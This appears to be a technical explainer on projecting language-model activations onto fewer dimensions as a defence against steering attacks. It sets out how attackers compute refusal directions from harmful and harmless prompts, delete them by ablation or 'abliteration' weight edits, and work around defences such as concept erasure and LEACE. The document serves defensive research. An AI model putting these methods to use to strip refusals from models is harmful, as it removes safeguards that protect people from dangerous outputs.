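# Projecting language-model representations onto fewer dimensions as a defence against steering attacks

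## Steering attacks and the activation space they use

A steering attack defeats a language model's safety training by editing its activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes between the prompt and the answer. The attacker does this without changing the prompt. A chat model that would normally refuse to explain how to build a bomb gives the instructions once the attacker has cancelled the right component of those vectors. Steering becomes an attack when it removes the model's tendency to refuse. As a general technique it is mostly harmless, and the same arithmetic can make a model answer in Spanish or write in lower case.

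Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, attributed part of this weakness to the number of dimensions in the vectors. They proposed projecting some of the vectors onto fewer dimensions and then retraining the model, hoping to preserve safe behaviour while removing the structure that attackers exploit. Judging that proposal requires knowing what an activation is and what an attacker does to it.

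### What an activation is

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of the experiments on this defence use Llama-2-7B, a model whose weights Meta released in 2023. It first turns each token into a vector of 4,096 numbers, a length called the hidden dimension, D. The vector then passes through 32 layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, producing a running total that researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

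Each layer makes two additions to the stream. One comes from a small neural network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which treats every token separately. The other comes from attention, which moves information between tokens. For attention, the layer multiplies each token's activation by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The inner product of one token's query with an earlier token's key is a score for how much the first token should draw on the second. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the token receives the correspondingly weighted sum of the values. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of the matrices Q, K and V, the computation is

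softmax(QKᵀ / √128) V

The 128 is the length of each query and key. Llama-2-7B runs this computation 32 times in parallel in every layer, each time with its own matrices. Each copy is called an attention head and has 4,096 / 32 = 128 dimensions. The layer joins the 32 outputs end to end into a vector of length 4,096, multiplies it by one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

In this model, "dimension" can therefore refer to the 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream or the 128 dimensions of an attention head. A defence can reduce either number, but shortening a head's queries and keys leaves the residual stream, where steering attacks take place, at its full length.

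### Concepts as directions

An activation is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a single coordinate may not mean anything by itself. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in that space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, credit the hypothesis's current popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, but the intuition goes back at least to the word vectors of 2013, in which the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same vector as the step from "man" to "woman". If a concept is a direction, then the inner product of an activation with that direction measures how strongly the activation expresses the concept, and adding or subtracting a multiple of the direction changes that strength.

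Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, on which all features are linear directions, from a weak one, on which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Language models arrange the days of the week and the months in circles, and they place the numbers in two-digit sums along a spiral. The weak version cannot be refuted this way, because its defender can always reply that it never covered the feature in question. The survey therefore proposes tying each claim to one model, one location in it, one feature and one set of inputs.

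How accurately a linear probe, a classifier that can draw only a flat boundary, reads a model's activations can depend heavily on how the feature is defined. In one experiment, researchers trained linear probes to read the board from the activations of a small model that predicted moves in the board game Othello. Probes that distinguished black stones from white reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes that distinguished "my stone" from "your stone" reached 99%, because the model represented the board linearly in those terms.

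Lee and colleagues also distinguish between the claim that a concept can be read from the activations and the claim that the model uses it to produce its output. The literature often conflates the two. A probe shows only that the concept can be read, so testing whether the model uses it requires editing the activation and seeing whether the behaviour changes accordingly. This matters for safety because a steering attack needs a direction that the model uses, and a defence might scramble what a probe can read while leaving such a direction in place.

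### From two sets of prompts to an edit

The usual way to find a candidate direction is almost embarrassingly simple. The attacker runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, records the activations at some layer and token position, and averages each set. The difference-in-means vector is

r = μ − ν

where μ is the average activation on the harmful prompts and ν the average on the harmless ones. Different layers and positions give different vectors. With N token positions and L layers there are N × L candidates, and in the procedure that Teo and colleagues follow, the attacker tries them on held-out prompts and keeps the one that best induces refusal when added and best suppresses it when removed. None of this involves training the model.

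The method has changed little since. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the same difference of averages, but between refused and non-refused prompts. It compares activations with the resulting direction at the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B and at the fifth from last in Llama-3.1-8B.

With r in hand there are two standard edits. Activation addition, which Teo and colleagues abbreviate as ActAdd, shifts an activation x by the whole vector at the chosen layer:

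x′ = x + r  (towards refusal)

x′ = x − r  (away from refusal)

A common variant first scales r to length one and then multiplies it by an adjustable strength. Directional ablation deletes the component of the activation along r, however large or small that component is. Writing r̂ = r / ‖r‖ for the vector of length one that points the same way as r,

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Teo and colleagues add the direction at a single layer but ablate it at every layer and token position, both before and after attention, so that no later layer can write it back into the residual stream.

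A made-up model with three dimensions instead of 4,096 shows the difference. Suppose two harmful prompts give the activations (14, 1, 2) and (6, 3, 8), and two harmless prompts give (11, 0, −2) and (3, 4, 4). No single coordinate separates the two kinds. In the first coordinate, the harmful values are 14 and 6 and the harmless ones are 11 and 3. The harmful average is μ = (10, 2, 5) and the harmless average is ν = (7, 2, 1), so r = (3, 0, 4). Its length is 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The component along r̂ does separate the two kinds, because it is 10 for both harmful prompts and 5 for both harmless ones.

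| Prompt | Activation | Component along r̂ | After activation addition | New component | After directional ablation | New component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (14, 1, 2) | 10 | (11, 1, −2), r subtracted | 5 | (8, 1, −6) | 0 |
| Harmful B | (6, 3, 8) | 10 | (3, 3, 4), r subtracted | 5 | (0, 3, 0) | 0 |
| Harmless A | (11, 0, −2) | 5 | (14, 0, 2), r added | 10 | (8, 0, −6) | 0 |
| Harmless B | (3, 4, 4) | 5 | (6, 4, 8), r added | 10 | (0, 4, 0) | 0 |

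Subtracting r takes the first harmful prompt to (11, 1, −2), next to the harmless prompt at (11, 0, −2). If the later layers of this toy model trigger a refusal whenever the component along r̂ is high, the model will now answer the prompt. Adding r to the harmless prompts makes the model refuse requests it should grant. Ablation removes the signal by setting the component along r̂ to zero for all four prompts. It also needs no choice of strength, because the formula subtracts each prompt's entire component along r̂.

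Real activations are much messier than this. Those from harmful prompts spread out along r̂ and probably overlap somewhat with those from harmless prompts. A shift large enough to change the model's behaviour can also garble its text.

An attacker can make the ablation permanent by editing the weights. This edit, informally called abliteration, removes the r̂ component from the output of every matrix that adds to the residual stream, so the model can no longer produce that component. The result is an ordinary model file that anyone can share and run without special software to edit activations.

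Ablation, like the proposed defence, reduces the number of dimensions. The four ablated activations in the table all lie in one plane, and in Llama-2-7B the same operation leaves 4,095 of the 4,096 dimensions usable. The attack differs from the defence in which dimensions it removes and in what the model learns afterwards.

### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) discovered that this crude method works on refusal, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, they found a single direction that largely controls whether the model refuses. Erasing it from the residual stream stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

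The second half of that result, in which adding the direction makes the models refuse harmless requests, is the stronger evidence. Deleting part of a network's activations might stop refusals merely by breaking something, but a new refusal is much harder to explain as damage. Together the two tests show that the models use the direction, which a probe could not have shown. They do not settle what the direction represents, because harmful and harmless prompts differ both in their content and in the reply the model is about to give, and an average over prompts mixes the two. The name "refusal direction" is a convenient label based on the vector's known effect.

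Teo and colleagues measured that effect on the chat version of Llama-2-7B with no defence in place. The model gave a stock refusal phrase on 97 of 100 harmful requests before the attack and on 3 under activation addition. Refusals of 100 harmless requests rose from none to all 100, the same swap as in the toy table. A single vector computed from averages reversed the refusal behaviour that developers instil in a chat model through several rounds of training.

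Later work gives a more complicated account of refusal, but models remain vulnerable to steering. *Minionese* (2026) summarises findings that families of directions can control refusal and that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, but steering along each produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing.

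### Who can mount the attack

Everything above assumes an attacker who can read and change a model's activations, or who has its weights and can change those. Someone who reaches a model only through a website or programming interface can send and receive text but cannot edit activations. The threat is therefore mainly to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and to closed models only if their weights leak or an insider turns against the developer. Getting such access to an open-weight model takes no special skill, and *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a realistic assumption for open families such as Gemma and Llama. The paper also shows that an attacker can tamper with steering vectors that users share for innocent purposes. In one example, someone who wanted only lower-case answers ends up with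 a model that complies with about half of the harmful requests it receives.

This threat model is hard on the defender. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot patch them or monitor their use, while the attacker can compute a new difference-in-means vector on the defended model and try as many layers as they like. The attacker can also fine-tune the model, and it was known before 2024 that a modest amount of further training on harmful examples undoes safety training. A defence against steering would therefore block only one of several attacks, but it would still have some value because steering takes unusually few resources.

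The hypothesis that inspired this defence does not make clear whether a smaller space would prevent steering attacks. A model with fewer dimensions would not necessarily have to give up concepts or stop representing them linearly, because directions can be told apart without being exactly perpendicular. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly so. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the hypothesis, shows that the number of features a layer can store can grow exponentially with its number of neurons, even if a linear rule must be able to read each one. This result concerns what is possible, not what trained models do. A model with half the dimensions may have ample room for everything that makes it useful, but also for a refusal direction. The defence needs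 a model with fewer usable dimensions that is still useful and still refuses, but has no direction an attacker can steer by.

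## What a projection onto fewer dimensions keeps

A projection onto fewer dimensions keeps some directions and discards the rest. By itself, it can stop a steering attack only if it discards the attacker's direction, so the outcome depends on which subspace the defender keeps.

### Rank and null space

Take K perpendicular vectors of length one and write them as the columns of a matrix U with D rows. The projection of an activation x onto the subspace they span is

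x′ = U Uᵀ x

The product Uᵀx is a list of K numbers, the coordinates of x within the subspace. Multiplying them by U gives a vector of length D. Some papers, such as *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms* (Freksen, 2021), call the K coordinates themselves the projection. Both versions contain the same information. A designer can use Uᵀ alone to get a shorter vector, but needs both matrices if the next layer requires a full-length one.

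The rank of a linear map is the number of dimensions its outputs span, which here is K. Its null space is the set of vectors it sends to zero, which here has D − K dimensions. If two activations differ only by a vector in the null space, the map gives the same output for both, so the difference cannot affect later layers. Directional ablation is a projection of rank D − 1 whose null space is the line along r̂.

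Averaging and then projecting gives the same result as projecting and then averaging. Writing W for any linear map,

Wμ − Wν = W(μ − ν) = Wr

An attacker who recomputes the difference-in-means vector on projected activations therefore gets the projection of the original vector, r. This projection is zero only if r lies entirely in the null space. Otherwise the attacker still has a vector to steer with, though it may be short compared with the other variation in the activations.

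| How the designer chooses the subspace | What the method preserves | What ends up in the null space |
|---|---|---|
| At random, without looking at any data | Distances and inner products between all points, approximately | Arbitrary directions, holding a similar share of every vector |
| By variance (principal component analysis) | The sampled activations, with the least total squared error | Directions along which the sample varies least |
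| By training (a linear autoencoder) | Whatever lowers the training loss | Directions the loss does not depend on |

### What a random projection guarantees

In 1984 William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss published a lemma showing that a random subspace is a surprisingly good choice. For any n points and any allowed distortion ε between 0 and 1, there is a map f into K dimensions, with K proportional to ln n / ε², such that every pair of points x and y satisfies

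(1 − ε) ‖x − y‖² ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² ≤ (1 + ε) ‖x − y‖²

The original dimension D does not appear in the formula for K. Dasgupta and Gupta (2003), in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, give a short argument for this. A random K-dimensional subspace captures on average a fraction K/D of a vector's squared length, and the actual fraction rarely strays far from the average. Multiplying the projected vectors by √(D/K) restores their lengths, approximately. Applied to the difference between two points, this preserves their distance. Dasgupta and Gupta then add up the chances of failure over all pairs and find that the total stays below one if

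K ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

For 200 prompts, with one activation each, 4 ln n is about 21.2, so keeping every squared distance within 50% of its original value (ε = 0.5) requires 255 dimensions. With K = 2,048, half the hidden dimension of Llama-2-7B, the formula guarantees an ε of about 0.15. It gives no guarantee for K = 64, because the denominator is at most 1/6 and K must therefore be at least 128. An attention head in Llama-2-7B has exactly 128 dimensions, so the formula gives no guarantee for any projection that shortens a head's vectors when there are 200 or more of them.

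Dasgupta and Gupta's argument guarantees only that a single random draw keeps every distance within the allowed error with probability at least 1/n, or 1 in 200 here, so their procedure redraws until it finds a map that does. The 200 activations span at most 200 dimensions, so projecting onto their span preserves every distance exactly with fewer than the 255 dimensions that the formula requires for a 50% error. But that subspace is fitted to those 200 activations and may badly distort distances to activations from the next prompt. A random map does not depend on the data, so a designer can choose one before seeing any prompt.

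The formula is pessimistic because it covers the worst of 19,900 pairs. The usual error for a single vector fixed in advance is much smaller. If the entries of the projection matrix are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/K, the squared length of f(x) is ‖x‖² times an average of K squared standard Gaussians. That average has a standard deviation of √(2/K).

Inner products behave similarly. Since 4 x·y = ‖x + y‖² − ‖x − y‖², a linear map that preserves lengths also preserves inner products, and Freksen gives the worst-case version:

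|f(x)·f(y) − x·y| ≤ ε ‖x‖ ‖y‖

When vectors x and y are projected onto K dimensions, the typical error in their inner product ranges from ‖x‖‖y‖/√K if they are perpendicular to √(2/K)‖x‖‖y‖ if they are parallel. The error scales with the vectors' lengths, not with the inner product itself, so it can be larger than a small inner product between two long vectors.

| K | ε guaranteed for 200 points | Typical error in one squared length | Typical error in the inner product of two perpendicular vectors, relative to ‖x‖‖y‖ |
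|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | none | 18% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 0.95 | 12.5% | 9% |
| 255 | 0.50 | 9% | 6% |
| 2,048 | 0.15 | 3% | 2% |

The typical errors in the table are for a Gaussian matrix. Projecting onto a truly random subspace and rescaling gives somewhat smaller errors when K is a large share of the original dimension. For example, going from 128 dimensions to 64 gives an error of about 12% in the squared length, instead of 18%.

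No map can improve much on the lemma in general. Freksen reports Larsen and Nelson's theorem that, for almost the whole range of ε, some sets of points need as many dimensions as the lemma uses, up to a constant factor. Sets with special structure can need fewer.

### The fast transform

Multiplying a vector by a dense K × D matrix takes K × D multiplications. The fast Johnson-Lindenstrauss transform, which Nir Ailon and Bernard Chazelle introduced in 2006, gives the same kind of guarantee with less arithmetic. Teo and colleagues use it in one of their two defences, where it shortens queries and keys. It is a product of three matrices:

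Φ = (1/√K) G H S

(The literature usually writes PHD, but D already stands for the hidden dimension here.) The matrices act from right to left:

1. S is diagonal. Each diagonal entry is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so S flips the signs of a random half or so of the coordinates.
2. H is a Walsh-Hadamard matrix, a square matrix whose entries are all +1/√D or −1/√D. The 2 × 2 version has rows (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Each larger one consists of four copies of the previous one, with the signs reversed in the lower right copy, all divided by √2. The construction requires D to be a power of two, which both 128 and 4,096 are. Other vectors need padding with zeros.
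3. G has K rows and D columns and is mostly zeros. Each entry is zero with probability 1 − q, and otherwise a Gaussian number with mean zero and variance 1/q.

Only G reduces the dimension. S and H preserve every length exactly, and they help keep a sparse G from badly distorting lengths. Suppose a vector has a single non-zero coordinate, as (1, 0, 0, 0) does. A sparse G might miss that coordinate almost entirely, or hit it and greatly overstate the length. H turns the vector into (½, ½, ½, ½), so it matters little which coordinates G picks. Without S, H would also turn (½, ½, ½, ½) back into a vector with a single non-zero coordinate. The random signs in S make this kind of concentration extremely unlikely when there are many dimensions. Fandina, Høgsgaard and Larsen (2022) explain in *The Fast Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform is Even Faster* that, after S and H are applied, all coordinates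 of a unit vector are at most of order √(ln n / D) with high probability.

In Ailon and Chazelle's analysis a q of order ln² n / D is enough, and the whole transform takes time of order

D ln D + K ln² n

The first term comes from the recursive structure of H, and the second comes from the non-zero entries of G. Fandina and colleagues showed that G can be even sparser, which reduces the second term by a factor of at least the order of min(ln n, ln(1/ε)/ε). They also proved that this analysis is tight. Going from 128 dimensions to 64, the dense matrix takes 8,192 multiplications, whereas H takes 896 additions and subtractions and G takes about 1,800 multiplications, assuming 200 points and setting the unspecified constant in q to one. The saving doesn't affect safety, because the fast transform aims to preserve the same distances as the dense one.

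### Why the steering direction survives a random projection

The harmful mean μ and the harmless mean ν are two points like any others. A map that preserves distances between points also preserves the distance between these two, and that distance is the length of the steering vector r. **A random projection alone therefore keeps the steering direction.**

The attacker needs only this one difference to survive, so the typical error is the relevant one. At K = 64, the squared length of f(r) is usually within about 18% of the original, so the length itself is within about 9%. Preserving the model's ordinary computation is harder because its attention layers depend on many query-key products at once. Teo and colleagues chose to project queries and keys because the transform should approximately preserve those products, but the explicit formula gives no such guarantee for a head cut from 128 dimensions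 to 64. If anything, a severe random projection is more likely to disrupt the model's ordinary computation than to remove the steering vector.

A difference between two averages may still be of little use if the activations around them are widely scattered, so it also matters whether a boundary between the two groups survives projection. The margin of a flat boundary is the distance from the boundary to the nearest point. The normalised margin divides each point's distance by the point's length. In *An Algorithmic Theory of Learning*, Arriaga and Vempala (2006) used random projection to learn concepts with a comfortable margin, which they call robust. They showed that a learner can find a robust flat boundary from a constant number of examples, however many attributes the examples have.

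The inner-product bound explains why the required K does not depend on the original dimension D. Each activation x has the overall average subtracted and is then scaled to length one, and w is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. If the normalised margin is γ, then w·x is at least γ for every harmful prompt and at most −γ for every harmless one. A projection changes each of these products by at most ε, so the two groups stay apart as long as ε is below γ. Setting ε to γ/2 preserves at least half the margin and requires a K that grows with ln n / γ². With 200 prompts and K = 2,048, any boundary with a normalised margin above about 0.15 can survive. The four toy prompts of the previous section, separated along r̂, have a normalised margin of 0.42.

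The normalisation is essential because random projection can fail to preserve an unnormalised margin. *Is margin preserved after random projection?* (2012) gives a counter-example in which the points are spread out parallel to the boundary. This leaves their distances to the boundary unchanged but makes the vectors longer, and the projection's error grows with their length. *Structure from Randomness* similarly gives error bounds for classifiers learned from randomly projected data that depend on the cosines between the classifier and the points. A concept with a very thin normalised margin could therefore become unreadable at K = 64, where the typical error is 12.5%. This would be poor protection, because the model would also lose every other concept with an equally thin margin, and an attacker could still compute the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

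### Projection by variance

Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses the subspace from data. It subtracts the average activation, finds the direction along which the sample varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the sample's covariance matrix, and the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the variances along them. Keeping the first K directions gives the K-dimensional projection with the smallest total squared error over the sample. Freksen points out that PCA minimises the average error but can distort an individual point badly, whereas a Johnson-Lindenstrauss map limits the worst-case distortion.

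PCA doesn't use the labels "harmful" and "harmless", so whether the projection keeps r depends on how much the difference between the groups contributes to the overall variance. In the toy example of four activations in three dimensions, the three components account for about 81%, 18.5% and 0.7% of the variance, and r̂ lies exactly along the second. Projecting onto the first two components therefore keeps all of the steering vector, while projecting onto only the first removes it and makes the harmful and harmless averages equal.

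An inequality extends this to real activations. If the sample contains equally many harmful and harmless prompts, the gap r between their means contributes (u·r)²/4 to the variance along any unit vector u. PCA discards only directions with variance at most λ_{K+1}, so the part of r that it discards has length at most 2√λ_{K+1}. PCA can therefore remove a long steering vector only when the activations vary even more in at least K other directions.

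Available evidence suggests that the safety contrast ranks high among the principal components, at least on prompts chosen to display it. In *Jailbreak Antidote*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran PCA on the last-token activations of harmful and benign prompts and took the first principal component as the safety direction. They made models with 2 to 72 billion parameters more or less cautious by shifting activations along it. A PCA projection fitted to the same prompts would keep that direction even at K = 1.

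Shen and colleagues also found that a few large coordinates dominate the direction. Adjusting about 5% of the coordinates, or about 200 of the 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, worked about as well as adjusting all of them. A designer who shortened activations to a few hundred well-chosen coordinates could therefore leave attackers with nearly everything they need.

The result depends on the sample used for the PCA. If half the prompts are harmful requests, the safety contrast will almost automatically rank near the top. In a PCA of ordinary text, where few prompts call for a refusal, the same direction might rank much lower, and keeping only a small number K of components could remove much of it. This would also remove every other rare distinction with similarly low variance, whether or not the model needed it.

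### Projection by training

A linear autoencoder learns a matrix W_down that reduces the activation from D numbers to K, and a matrix W_up that expands the result back to D. The combined map has a rank of at most K, so its null space has at least D − K dimensions. Unlike a true projection, it may also stretch, shrink or rotate what it keeps.

The best linear autoencoder trained only to reproduce its input does no better than PCA, and on centred data it keeps the same subspace of leading components. If it is instead trained on something else, such as the answers the whole model gives, as Teo and colleagues do with their Bottleneck model, it keeps the directions that help produce those answers. It can then keep a low-variance direction that PCA would discard, or drop a high-variance one that isn't needed for the answers.

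This is the only one of the three methods that could, in principle, treat the refusal direction differently from the rest of the model's representation. However, when the autoencoder sits between two layers, the later layers receive only those K numbers per token. If the model still refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones, the K numbers must preserve some difference between the two groups. That difference does not have to be a gap between their averages. One group could surround the other, with both centred on the same point, which would make the difference-in-means vector zero. But the loss Teo and colleagues use rewards good answers and refusals, and has no term that penalises a gap between the averages.

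### How low-dimensional a language model's information is

How useful a model remains after any of these projections depends on how many dimensions its information occupies. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) examined 11 models with 768 to 5,120 dimensions. They ran scientific abstracts from six fields through each model, recorded the last token's activation in every layer, and tested whether a flat boundary could separate each pair of fields without error. In the later layers, a flat boundary separated most of the 15 pairs without error, with computer science and electrical engineering the usual exception. Most pairs remained highly separable even when the researchers masked 50–60% of the keywords. They conclude that high-level semantic information consistently lies in low-dimensional subspaces.

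Safety-related behaviour showed the same kind of structure. In models with safety training, benign, harmful and adversarially worded prompts formed separate clusters that a flat boundary could divide. The models also separated identical questions with and without a one-sentence instruction to reason step by step. The ordinary steering method, adding the difference between the two groups' average activations to the last token's activation, reliably induced step-by-step answers.

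Separability can be weak evidence, though. In a space with at least as many dimensions as there are points, a flat boundary can divide almost any set of points, even if they are labelled at random. Saglam and colleagues dropped two fields for this reason, because each had fewer than 4,000 abstracts. Similarly, 200 prompts in 4,096 dimensions will look perfectly separable whatever the model represents, so only a test on new prompts is informative. Saglam and colleagues also report a low intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which the data vary locally. The data may lie along a curved surface, which can extend through many more dimensions than it has itself, so a flat projection onto that few dimensions can lose information. For example, a spiral staircase is roughly a one-dimensional path, but flattening it onto a floor plan puts every storey in the same place.

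If the useful information lies in a flat subspace of t dimensions, random projection has a stronger guarantee than the one for n points. Freksen cites a result that a K of order t ln(t/ε) / ε² approximately preserves distances throughout the subspace, including those between untried prompts. A defender could then greatly reduce the dimension with little harm to the model. But if the refusal direction lies in the same subspace, as the clusters in safety-trained models suggest it might, the projection preserves it just as well.

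## Deleting a safety direction and deleting safety

Since random and variance-based projections tend to keep the steering direction, a designer could choose a subspace that excludes it. The smallest such change removes only r̂, but this is directional ablation, the same operation the attack uses. A developer who applied it throughout an aligned model without retraining would remove the model's refusals before release. Discarding another 2,000 dimensions would not restore the refusals. Projecting at a single early layer might do less harm, because later layers can write the component along r̂ back into the residual stream, but the attacker can then find it there too.

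Arditi and colleagues first announced their result in an online post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, which suggests why this deletion does so much damage. They proposed that many kinds of harmful request produce one intermediate feature, which then produces the refusal. If they are right, an aligned model has no other route from request to refusal. They also said they did not fully understand how the model computes the direction from harmful text or turns it into a refusal, so a designer can hardly build a second route by hand. Retraining has to find one that doesn't run through another direction the attacker can compute in the same way.

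### What "gone" can mean

A claim that the safety direction is gone could mean that the information is absent, that a linear classifier cannot read it, or that the model does not use it.

Later layers can compute only from the activations that reach them. If those activations contain nothing that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, at any token the layers can see, retraining those layers cannot restore selective refusal. The model may answer everything or refuse everything. Steering is then pointless for the attacker, because the defence itself has removed the model's ability to refuse only harmful requests.

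If the information is present but a linear classifier cannot detect it, the model can still refuse, because its later layers are nonlinear. The difference-in-means vector is then zero, as shown below, so an attacker using the usual method has nothing to add or delete.

A probe can also read the information from a layer where the model doesn't use it. *LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) reports something close to this in the language model BERT. Linear probes detected a word's part of speech best in BERT's earlier layers, but erasing that information did the most damage at layer 11. A direction that the model ignores looks like a good decoy, since deleting it doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

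It is a poor decoy, though, if the model's real signal is also linear. Suppose the defended model ignores the old direction and refuses when some other component, v·x, is high. The harmful and harmless averages then differ along v by

v·μ − v·ν = v·r

An attacker who recomputes r on the defended model and subtracts it from a harmful activation lowers v·x by exactly the gap between the two averages along v. Ablating r̂ also works, because it makes the two averages equal along every direction, including v. The attack fails only if the signal the model relies on has no gap between its averages, or if the model uses that signal at a layer or token the attacker does not modify.

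| State of the information | Can the model still refuse selectively? | Does difference-in-means steering still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No | There is no selective refusal left to attack |
| Present but linearly unreadable | Yes, if later layers compute the distinction nonlinearly | No, because r is zero |
| Readable but unused | Only if refusal depends on something else | Yes, if that something else has a gap between its averages |

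A projection defence therefore needs the harmful–harmless distinction to be unreadable to a linear classifier while the model goes on using it.

### Four points with no difference in means

A two-dimensional example shows that this combination is possible. Let the harmful prompts have activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the harmless ones (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0), so r = 0. Activation addition then changes nothing, and directional ablation is undefined because a zero vector can't be normalised to give r̂.

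The information is all there, however. The product of the two coordinates is 1 for both harmful prompts and −1 for both harmless ones. A small neural network can compute an equivalent score,

|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|

which is 2 for the harmful points and −2 for the harmless ones. Each absolute value takes two ordinary rectified units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so an MLP with four such units is enough. A model that refuses whenever the score is positive refuses perfectly.

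An attacker who suspects a nonlinear code can still steer the model, for example by sorting the prompts by x₁ before averaging. The harmful activation minus the harmless one is (0, 2) among prompts with x₁ = 1 and (0, −2) among those with x₁ = −1. These vectors cancel in the overall average, but each can be used to steer activations within its own group. Subtracting (0, 2) from the harmful point (1, 1) gives the harmless point (1, −1).

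Another way is to train a nonlinear classifier and follow its gradient. *Shielded Representations* (2023) removes sensitive attributes this way, moving each vector towards the surface where a neural network can no longer distinguish the groups. For the classifier f(x) = x₁x₂, the gradient is (1, 1) at (1, 1) and (−1, 1) at (1, −1), so the vectors for different prompts move in different directions. One step of the projection formula takes (1, 1) to (½, ½), which reduces the product from 1 to ¼. Further steps bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

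Ordinary ablation still works here if the attacker guesses the direction. Setting x₂ to zero makes the score zero for all four points, and the model stops refusing. A zero difference in means prevents the standard method from finding the direction, but the model remains vulnerable to having it deleted. Guessing is easy in two dimensions but would require a search in 4,096, so the protection depends on how hard that search is.

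### Erasing a concept from vectors

Researchers had studied how to remove a concept from a model's vectors, called concept erasure, for some years before the work on refusal, mostly to stop classifiers from relying on gender or race. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative null-space projection in *Null It Out*. The method trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects every vector onto the classifier's null space so that the classifier becomes useless, and repeats both steps on the projected vectors until no linear classifier does better than guessing the larger group. Each round removes one dimension if the concept has two values, and Ravfogel and colleagues describe the method as a form of linear dimensionality reduction.

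They tested it on word vectors, using 7,500 words with a male bias, 7,500 with a female bias and 7,500 neutral ones. Before the projection, a linear classifier distinguished male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of projection, its accuracy was 49.3%, no better than chance, but a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. The vectors still contained gender information that a linear classifier could not detect, much as in the four-point example.

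Ravfogel and colleagues also warned that this protection holds only over a dataset as a whole. Gender might be unreadable across all professions but still readable among nurses. Similarly, for refusal, the averages might coincide over a broad mixture of prompts but still differ between, for example, requests for malware and ordinary programming questions. An attacker would then compute the vector on that topic alone, as in the sorting trick above.

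Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) that a single projection, along the difference between the two groups' averages, protects against linear classifiers about as well as thirty-five rounds and disturbs the rest of the space less. Their method, Mean Projection, removes the same component as directional ablation. The method that stops a classifier from using gender can therefore also stop a model from refusing, if the two groups are harmful and harmless prompts.

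### What LEACE guarantees

Belrose and colleagues introduced LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which guarantees linear guardedness. This means that, for every loss function that is convex in the prediction, including cross-entropy, no linear predictor of the concept has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. They proved that this condition holds if and only if every group has the same average vector.

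One half of the proof uses the fact that a convex loss averaged over a group is at least as large as the loss at the group's average score. If the groups share an average vector, any linear score has the same average in every group, so its loss cannot be lower than that of a constant set to that average. For the other half, if the average vectors differ, a small weight on the difference between them lowers the cross-entropy loss below that of any constant.

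By the theorem, a linear map W produces guarded vectors exactly when Wr = 0. Under the same condition, an attacker who recomputes the difference-in-means vector gets zero. A linear projection therefore cannot remove the difference-in-means vector while leaving harmfulness linearly readable at the same place, so later layers cannot read harmfulness linearly from there either.

Guardedness in this sense is weaker than it may sound. Ravfogel and colleagues had defined it by accuracy, and the four points fail their test because the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 separates (1, 1) from the other three, classifying three of the four correctly. The points pass the test of Belrose and colleagues because the loss on the remaining point cancels the gain. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that a linear score can still help rank prompts when the averages are equal. If one harmful prompt scores 3, three others score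 −1 and all harmless prompts score 0, both averages are zero, but a randomly chosen harmful prompt ranks below a harmless one three times out of four.

Many maps satisfy Wr = 0. LEACE chooses the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance. For two groups, with overall average m and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, its formula reduces to

x′ = x − r · [rᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m)] / [rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r]

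If m is zero and Σ is the identity matrix, LEACE is the same as directional ablation. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering used to delete a concept is a special case of LEACE for data standardised in this way. With other data, LEACE uses correlations between the coordinates to repair part of the damage. An example from Belrose and colleagues illustrates this, with "harmful" and "harmless" replacing their abstract labels.

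| Activation | Kind | After ablation | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | Harmful | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | Harmful | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (1, 0) | Harmless | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
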